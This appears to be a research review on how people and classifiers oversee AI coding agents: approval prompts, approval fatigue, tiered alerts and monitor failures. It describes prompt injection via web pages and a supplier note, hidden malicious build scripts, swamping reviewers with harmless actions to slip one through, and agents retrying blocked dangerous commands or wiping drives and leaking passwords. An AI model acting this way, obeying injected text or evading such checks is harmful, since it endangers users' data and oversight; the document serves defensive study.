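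Stanton and colleagues treat this as evidence against removing alerts, but it supports removing irrelevant ones during a flood, because the rest then arrive more slowly. Their experiment separated the two effects by keeping the speed fixed, which wouldn't happen in a real control room. The slower speeds gave equally good results, so removing alerts may do little for detection once they arrive slowly enough. With only five people in each of the nine groups, the experiment could also have missed an effect of the share of targets.

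A designer can limit the loss of information by removing alerts selectively, for example by keeping the information on the display without interrupting anyone. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive* describes an analysis of 158,794 drug alerts from six months at an academic medical centre. A very small number of drug pairs caused a large share of the interruptions. An expert panel reviewed the 49 most frequent alerts and judged that two-thirds did not need to interrupt the doctor.

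Correcting the rule behind an alert can also remove many false alerts. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 "very severe" alerts, one combination of two types of blood thinner caused 49.8% of them. Taking both at once can cause dangerous bleeding, so hiding the alert would be risky. But *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* attributes some of the hospital's false alerts to software that compared drugs over too long a period. A patient switching from one blood thinner to the other could set off such an alert without ever taking both at once. A shorter comparison period could remove those alerts and keep the ones for patients who are taking both.

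## How well people catch dangerous actions by AI agents

Hospital software interrupts a doctor when an order matches a rule about a particular harm. Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, interrupt much more freely. Before running a command or changing a file, they often show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, so a request to delete a database can look much like a request to list the files in a folder.

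An approval prompt works like an alert from a binary system with a very lenient threshold. Nearly every prompt concerns a harmless action, so the prompts have a very low positive predictive value (PPV). Given the cry-wolf effect and probability matching, one would expect users to approve almost everything, and the largest direct test suggests they do.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

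Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

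Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which software, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The rest of this table follows from those figures.

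| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so their check added less than it would have if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

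### How far the result reaches

With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two points either way. How well the figure describes people at work is less certain. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, so users working on their own projects might refuse more often. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

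Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the average could mean that a careful seventh of testers would refuse nearly every such command, or that every tester would notice about one in seven. In the simulated chemical plant, similar averages hid people's opposite habits. A company could assign careful people to review risky work only if such people exist, so it would handle the two cases differently.

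The article also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts. Without that figure, readers can't calculate sensitivity (d′) or tell whether the testers failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to refuse anything.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was explaining why auto mode would become the default for many customers a week later. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch than everyday cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier company figures for real use, in which the classifier missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the others. That miss rate is still far below the testers' 86%.

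In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic reported that none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, in tests it commissioned from another company. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

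The study compared people with software. All the testers had the same type of prompt, so the result can't show whether a red label on dangerous commands would have helped them catch more.

### What users approve in practice

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, published by scalex.dev, quotes an earlier company figure of roughly 93%. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

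Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single approval prompts. Anthropic offers this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which may well be true, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, in which 65% said they stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan shows whether the agent has understood the task, which a one-line command rarely does. Users may also reject a plan simply to ask for a better one.

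Many users choose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The approval rate excludes these unprompted actions, so it overstates how much people check.

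Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. If auto mode led to more flags for minor problems, the percentage of its flagged sessions with a seriously harmful action would fall even if auto mode were no safer.

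In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. These included reading secret files, running destructive commands and changing live systems. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did this, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking the finished code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code.

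Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more prompts, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits and were not a representative sample, so the survey is better evidence of which developers check more than of how often they check.

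### What a command doesn't reveal

Reading a prompt carefully helps only if the prompt contains the information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 of the reports, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or leaking a password. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

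User review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. The two groups overlap slightly. The larger group is weak evidence of how well people read prompts, because there was often no prompt to read.

Close reading can fail when a reviewer sees only a harmless-looking command and not the code it runs. In one report, a user approved "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues describe how a standard build command could run a script hidden in a downloaded component, which then reads the user's private login key. scalex.dev describes an agent that edits a file without needing approval, then asks to run an innocent-looking command that uses it. Willison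 doubts that auto mode could stop a similar attack, in which a harmless-sounding instruction fetches files that include a malicious package.

Public reports can't show how often any of this happens. People are more likely to report a lost drive than a dangerous command they refused in time, and nobody knows how many actions the agents took without trouble. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand to define the categories and later checked the agent's work.

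### Four approval screens

A November 2026 experiment tested whether more information on the screen helps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". It then asks permission to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

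Eighty unpaid volunteers decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer had to judge whether this was allowed.

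The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the published approval rates. Refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit, and refusing a legitimate one counts as a false alert.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
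| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| Statement of consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

Participants with more information were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but they also became more willing to refuse. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% on the first screen to 24.2% on the fourth. Greater willingness to refuse would have lowered them only to about 43% on its own, so more than half of the improvement came from telling the requests apart.

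The evidence for the consequence statement itself is weaker, since the last two screens contained the same facts. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the full log. When a violation depended on several linked steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a long chain of events.

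The statements in the experiment were also correct, whereas a real system would need software to work out each consequence. In a separate test, the researchers' program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The experiment didn't test whether people notice when a statement is wrong or missing.

Real reviewers would also see far fewer unsafe requests. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers who judged like the fourth group would refuse about 142 legitimate requests out of every 1,000 requests they saw. They would probably soon start approving more. Answering 100 prompts a day would also take about 55 minutes with the fourth screen, compared with 27 minutes with the short descriptions. The fourth screen is therefore more promising for a few important decisions than for every command.

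### Fatigue, habit or missing information

Companies often explain careless approval as "approval fatigue". In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the term means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, call it a core vulnerability. The term can cover both tiredness and habit. Lacking the information to judge is a third explanation, and each of the three predicts a different pattern.

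| Explanation | Early in a session | After many prompts | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Reviewers catch most dangers | Worse until they rest | Breaks or fewer prompts |
| Habit | Experienced users already miss many | Worse, and rest helps little | Dangerous prompts that look different |
| Missing information | Reviewers miss many | Little change | More evidence on the screen |

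Tiredness during the session can't explain most of the misses in Anthropic's study. If testers had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, as they did early on, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, and 874 testers would still have approved. Some testers may have picked up a habit of approving commands in their earlier work.

Either fatigue or habit could explain the later fall from 17% to 5%, and the study did not include breaks or change the prompts' appearance, which could have helped tell the two apart. The fall may also partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. People who clicked through prompts quickly might have reached the fiftieth prompt sooner, and would have been more likely to approve a dangerous command at any point.

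Missing information explains more of the errors in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. People with the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though the sessions lasted about 20 minutes and included only 12 test decisions, which left little time for fatigue or a new habit to develop. Adding facts reduced the errors. Missing information was probably less of a problem in Anthropic's study, where the command itself was clearly dangerous.

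Whether people are looking for danger may also matter. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. Across 40,000 plays, they missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The players knew the point of the game was to catch threats. But the two groups saw different commands, and the game's author accepts that several of the game's commands were ambiguous without more context, so the gap is not a precise measure of the effect of vigilance.

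Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) over a period of months. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

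Yu and colleagues consider justified trust, growing workload and habit as explanations, and favour habit because comments fell as approvals rose. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out justified trust. Reviewing finished code also differs from approving an action before it happens.

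People may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted how closely they checked an AI's work to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some also described approving actions without thinking about the content, and participants didn't always notice at the time that they were paying less attention. Someone reading a log of quick approvals therefore can't tell whether a person decided against a closer check or approved without thinking.

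*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose judgement gets worse with every action sent for approval. In the model, sending more actions can make the whole system less safe. This result comes from calculations that assume reviewers tire in this way, not from observations of people.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers could place dangerous prompts at random points, give some reviewers a break, change how the prompts look for others, and record refusals of harmless prompts throughout. None of the studies described here did all of this.

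### Do stronger warnings help?

No published experiment appears to vary the number of alert levels shown to people reviewing AI agents' actions. The closest one varied the strength of a warning. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with the help of an agent that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Each participant had one of three warnings: a general notice at the start, a reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious.

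| Warning | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

The paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes, either about 100 people per warning or 183, 60 and 60. With either set, the difference between the opening notice and the interrupting alert is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be. The interrupting alert was stronger than the notice, and it also appeared at the moment when something was wrong, so people could tell from its timing where to look.

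The interrupting alert helped more when people could easily check the output. In a web search task, where checking was easy, detection rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the interrupting alert. In an email task that needed a more detailed check, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants who missed the manipulation trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took them as a sign that the system was well protected.

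These participants were using an agent's output, not answering approval prompts, and each saw only one kind of warning, so they never had to learn how a yellow alert differed from a red one. Research on chatbots also suggests that stronger wording may not change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot that had either no label or one of three increasingly severe ones. The two more severe labels made people think less well of the chatbot, but had little effect on how far its advice influenced them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) similarly reports that chatbot users carried on without responding to most real-time warnings, although they rated many of them as helpful.

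## Choosing alert levels for human review of AI systems

A company that wants people to review what its AI agents do has to decide how many alert levels to show the reviewers. The designer has to judge which results from simulated plants and cockpits would still hold for AI agents.

### How an agent differs from a chemical plant

Dangerous actions by agents are probably much rarer than faults were in the main studies of extra alert levels, where 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. Anthropic tested the classifier behind auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions but only 52 real dangerous ones. Anthropic collected the two sets separately, so these numbers don't give a rate, but they show how hard dangerous examples are to find.

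An agent's dangerous action can also look reasonable, since it may be wrong only because the user didn't want it. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to a command that overwrites the project's shared history. Students in the plant could use a heat image to check whether a container was faulty, but an agent's reviewer has to work out what the user meant, which takes longer and can still give the wrong answer.

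People may also disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports a Fleiss' κ of 0.52 for three AI personas that labelled 125 agent actions (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the reviewers weren't human and the paper's author deliberately chose many hard cases, the figure doesn't show how often people would disagree about everyday actions. Such disagreement can, however, change a monitor's measured positive predictive value (PPV). The "pragmatic" persona labelled 87 of the actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45, so a monitor that flagged all 125 would have had a PPV of 30% by the first persona's labels and 64% by the second's.

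Even one user can judge the same action by two standards. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking an airport ride that the user requested. The task requires the booking, but the user may still want the agent to ask first. A company therefore has to decide what its alerts should catch before anyone can measure how often they are right.

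Finally, the monitor's confidence may be wrong. A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the actions it rates as 80% likely to be dangerous are dangerous. Calibration can fail when a monitor moves from testing to everyday use. If half the actions in a test are dangerous, a certain reading might mean a 97% chance that an action is dangerous. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous in everyday use, the same reading means a 3% chance.

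### A hypothetical day

In this invented example, a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The designer then adds a stricter threshold, at which the monitor catches 60% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. Actions above the stricter threshold get a strong alert and those between the two thresholds get a weak one, so the alert level shows how likely an action is to be dangerous.

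| Alert | Number | Dangerous | Harmless | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 109 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Strong | 11 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Weak | 98 | 3 | 95 | 3% |

The extra level makes the strong alert far more reliable than the alert in a one-level system, and levels helped in the plant when this was true. If reviewers respond to PPV as the students there did, they will deal with the strong alerts and ignore nearly all the weak ones, including three that flag dangerous actions.

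Reviewers may not settle into this pattern as easily as the students, who had learned beforehand how reliable each lamp was. A reviewer on the hypothetical day sees only six true strong alerts and may never find out whether an action they approved did harm. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the strong alert's PPV would fall from 55% to 11%.

Whether a weak alert deserves a response depends on how harmful the action would be as well as how likely it is to be dangerous. If the alert flags 95 harmless actions for every three dangerous ones, stopping them all is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action is more than about 32 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a ratio of 50 for actions that should never run and 5 for those that only need approval. By those figures, a 3% chance of danger is enough to justify stopping an agent from deleting a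 customer database, but not from changing a setting that someone can easily restore.

### Five uses for the weak alerts

An alert level is useful only if it changes what someone does, so the designer needs a plan for the 98 weak alerts. The table compares five plans, assuming that people review every strong alert and never make a mistake.

| What happens to weak alerts | Alerts people review | Dangerous actions that get through | Harmless actions blocked by software |
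|---|---|---|---|
| People review them all | 109 | 1 | 0 |
| People review a random fifth | 31 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Software gathers more evidence first | 18 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Software blocks them | 11 | 1 | 95 |
| The actions run without an alert | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Reviewing every alert takes about an hour at 33 seconds each, the median time for the consequence screen tested by Hossain and colleagues. Reviewing only the strong alerts takes six minutes. The extra work also affects how well people review. Adding the weak alerts gives the reviewer nine dangerous actions to catch instead of six, but if the extra work reduces the share they catch by more than a third, they will catch fewer in total than with the strong alerts alone.

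Reviewing a random sample of weak alerts stops few dangerous actions, but it shows how often those alerts are right. Reviewers who checked a fifth of the weak alerts over 20 days would see about 390 alerts and find about 12 dangerous actions. The designer could use those results to decide whether to move the threshold. Sampling makes most sense where someone can undo an action afterwards, because four out of five weak alerts get no review.

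The figures for gathering more evidence come from auto mode. Its classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If this flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. According to Anthropic, the second check cut the share of safe actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. It therefore removed about 95% of the false alerts and lost about 11% of the true ones. With the same performance on the 98 weak alerts, a second check would leave about seven, with a PPV of 37%. Its performance would probably be worse, because weak alerts are harder to judge. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 examples, and the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

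Giving a monitor more information can also reduce the share of attacks it misses. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. When Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Neither this result nor the previous one required human review.

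Automatic blocking stops as many dangerous actions as a perfect reviewer would, but it also blocks 95 actions needlessly. These needless blocks may do little harm when the agent is writing code, because it can often find another way to do the task. They would do much more harm if the agent were ordering medicine for a patient.

### What a tired reviewer would catch

The table above assumes a reviewer who never tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models one who judges perfectly up to some number of alerts, the reviewer's capacity, and then gets worse:

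chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (alerts reviewed − capacity)

The chance never falls below 20%. Applying this formula to the hypothetical day gives the number of dangerous actions the reviewer would stop.

| Capacity | Strong alerts only | All alerts in mixed order | Strong alerts first, then weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 alerts | 6.0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 50 alerts | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

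A reviewer with a capacity of 25 does worse with all the alerts in mixed order than with the strong ones alone, but does best by using the levels to decide what to review first. This is the strongest argument for a second level in the example, and it depends on the agents being able to wait. If an agent stops work until someone answers its weak alert, users will press for an answer or switch the alerts off.

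In the paper's own simulations on its 125 difficult actions, sending only some of them to a person also worked better than sending them all. With a capacity of 50, the simulated reviewer let 39% of the dangerous actions through when every action was sent for review. Sending only 72% of the actions reduced this to 22%, even though some dangerous ones then ran without review.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a monitor that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the monitor sent only 26% of routine actions, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones. A weak alert level that triggers easily could therefore help an attacker wear reviewers out.

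All these results depend on an assumed decline in attention, not a measured one. They also assume that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, unlike the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

### Tiered approval

Many proposed and existing designs sort actions into tiers and interrupt people for only some of the actions. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes three tiers, in which the system approves an action automatically, notifies a person, or requires approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking first for actions the system must always block, then for those it can always allow, and sending the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

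These tiers mainly indicate severity, while the strong and weak alerts in the hypothetical day indicate likelihood. The two can conflict. Deleting a database belongs in the top tier even if the user has just asked for it and it is almost certainly legitimate. If both kinds of level appear in the same red and yellow, reviewers will confuse them, as people confuse weather advisories with watches.

"Notify" also differs from a yellow lamp, though both are middle levels. It requires no decision before the action runs, so it doesn't interrupt the reviewer, but it can't prevent harm. It suits reversible edits, but not emails to customers.

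Commercial products use different sets of alert levels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes a coding tool, Cursor, in which administrators can allow an action, warn about it, require an extra step or deny it. OpenAI's Codex runs actions automatically inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and asks for approval only when an action would reach outside it. Reviewers can learn that this is what a prompt means, and they don't have to interpret a risk score.

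The number of tiers affects more than what reviewers see on screen. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* points out that too coarse a classification blocks safe actions, while too fine a one becomes hard to maintain. The paper reports no experiment showing where the balance lies, and Roitman's three tiers are also only a proposal.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a user study that compares reviewing every action, reviewing only those that a model escalates, and writing standing rules in advance. The model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and escalated 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task. These overreaches made up 39% of the actions shown to participants who reviewed everything and 70% of those shown to participants who reviewed only escalated actions. Reviewers in everyday use would see far lower shares.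 The study compares who makes each decision and does not test how many alert levels a person should see.

### How auto mode routes actions

Anthropic has widely deployed a version of tiered approval in which software replaces the human reviewer at almost every step. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later. A classifier checks everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

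If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is available to approve actions, the program stops. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside server. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

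Three blocks in a row are much stronger evidence than one. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. In practice the errors are probably related, because an agent whose harmless command is blocked may try a similar one. A return to manual approval could therefore mean that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misclassifying the task's harmless actions.

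Waiting for repeated blocks also gives a persistent agent several chances. If an agent tries three dangerous variants of the same action, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through before the user hears about it. This sequence should be rare because the agent tends to look for a safer route, but repeated blocks still can't be the only reason to call a person.

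The study with 1,053 testers compared people against the classifier, so it didn't test the return to manual approval. After that return, the user sees ordinary prompts again, and nothing in the published description suggests that they look different. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Caps on workload and planted test cases

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, proposes limiting how many actions each reviewer handles in each risk tier. Alarm-management standards set similar limits for control rooms, but responding to an alert about a pump may take more or less time than judging a user's intentions. A company would have to measure how long its own reviewers take.

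A cap also needs a rule for what happens when reviewers reach it. With a limit of 25 alerts on the hypothetical day, a reviewer could handle the 11 strong alerts and 14 of the weak ones. The remaining 84 actions must wait, run or be refused. If the designer doesn't choose one of these, the software's default will apply, and an attacker may be able to predict it.

Reid and colleagues also propose inserting artificial failures among the actions sent for approval and recording how many the reviewers detect. Without these artificial failures, a company can count the actions its reviewers refuse but not the dangerous ones they approve, because a wrongly approved action may leave no sign.

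Measuring a reviewer's detection rate reliably takes many test cases. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. If the reviewer catches 75 of 100, the range narrows to 66% to 82%. Planting 100 cases at five a day would take 20 working days.

Adding five test cases to the 98 weak alerts would also raise the share of dangerous-looking actions from 3% to 8%. This might keep reviewers more attentive, but it could also make them suspect that every real danger is a test. The planted cases need to resemble real failures, including the plausible ones, and must do no harm if someone approves them, as in Anthropic's study. That study shows that planted cases can reveal missed dangers, but it doesn't show that using them regularly improves reviewers' attention.

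### Showing people the monitor's confidence

Instead of two or three levels, a designer could show a percentage or label each alert "certain" or "uncertain". Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, consider these options for security analysts, who decide whether to escalate or close alerts about possible network attacks. They conclude that well-designed confidence displays greatly reduce missed attacks, but they used fixed decision rules in place of real analysts. The paper describes a study with 40 people only as a future plan.

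The table gives the results for one of the two detectors they used.

| Rule in place of the analyst | Missed attacks | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate at 50% confidence or more | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Escalate at 70% or more, uncorrected confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Escalate at 9% or more, corrected confidence | 2,286 | 20,396 |

The last rule misses far fewer attacks largely because it escalates at only 9% confidence. The simulation doesn't include a 9% rule with uncorrected confidence, so it can't show how much the correction helped. The 9% threshold comes from treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alert. The paper makes the sensible point that a percentage means little until someone connects it to a decision.

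Chowdhury and Tanvir also add a "high uncertainty" label for alerts with confidence between 45% and 55%, which the simulated analyst must always escalate. But the rule already escalates every alert above 9%, so this label never changes a decision.

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) reports a study in which 78 professional annotators marked every face in 30-second videos so that software could blur the faces. One group had no AI help, another had a "restrained" AI that suggested only faces detected with high confidence, and a third had a "zealous" AI that also suggested many doubtful ones.

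Annotators with the zealous AI averaged 0.73 hours per video, compared with 0.91 hours with the restrained AI and 1.05 hours with none. They also found a larger share of the faces than annotators with the restrained AI did. When the researchers later removed the AI, annotators who had used the restrained AI were slower than both other groups and missed more faces than annotators who had used the zealous one.

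This result may not support showing reviewers every weak alert, because the work differed in ways that favoured the zealous AI. Removing a false track of boxes took two clicks, while adding a missing face could mean adjusting a box across many frames. The zealous AI's published accuracy score also implies that at least about 83% of its boxes were correct, compared with 3% of the weak alerts in the hypothetical day. The two AIs also used different software to follow faces from frame to frame, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

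Before the main experiment, Xu and colleagues tried labelling each suggestion "Certain" or "Uncertain". They dropped the labels after screen recordings and comments from annotators in the pilot showed that they complicated the task and caused confusion. The pilot sessions had only ten people each, and the paper gives no measurements of the effect. The pilot is still some of the most direct evidence that professionals can find added confidence labels on AI suggestions unhelpful, perhaps because these annotators had to inspect every box whatever its label.

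### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, which won't include every coding agent. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

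Article 14 doesn't specify a number of alert levels or require a person to approve every action. A company could comply with two levels or four, but a level that reviewers regularly misread would be hard to reconcile with the duty to help them interpret the output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

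These duties don't apply yet. According to the dates given with the text of *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines.

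Knowing about automation bias may not help reviewers much if the screen encourages it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on AI providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer who knows about the bias can still approve the hundredth prompt of the afternoon without reading it. Planted test cases would give a company better evidence of effective oversight than records of completed training.

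### More levels or fewer alerts

One argument for more levels is that reviewers have limited attention. On the hypothetical day, levels let a reviewer deal with six dangerous actions in the first 11 alerts, instead of having to find them among 109. Reviewers may also prefer to concentrate on doubtful cases. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes. Many participants tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as making sure borderline cases were marked fairly. The workshops recorded experiences rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether participants judged borderline cases well.

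The opposing view is that software should settle the middle cases and show people only the alerts that need them. The 3% PPV and people's poor record of answering routine prompts both support this. But if nobody reviews the weak alerts, people can miss that the threshold is wrong or that the agents have started making a new kind of mistake.

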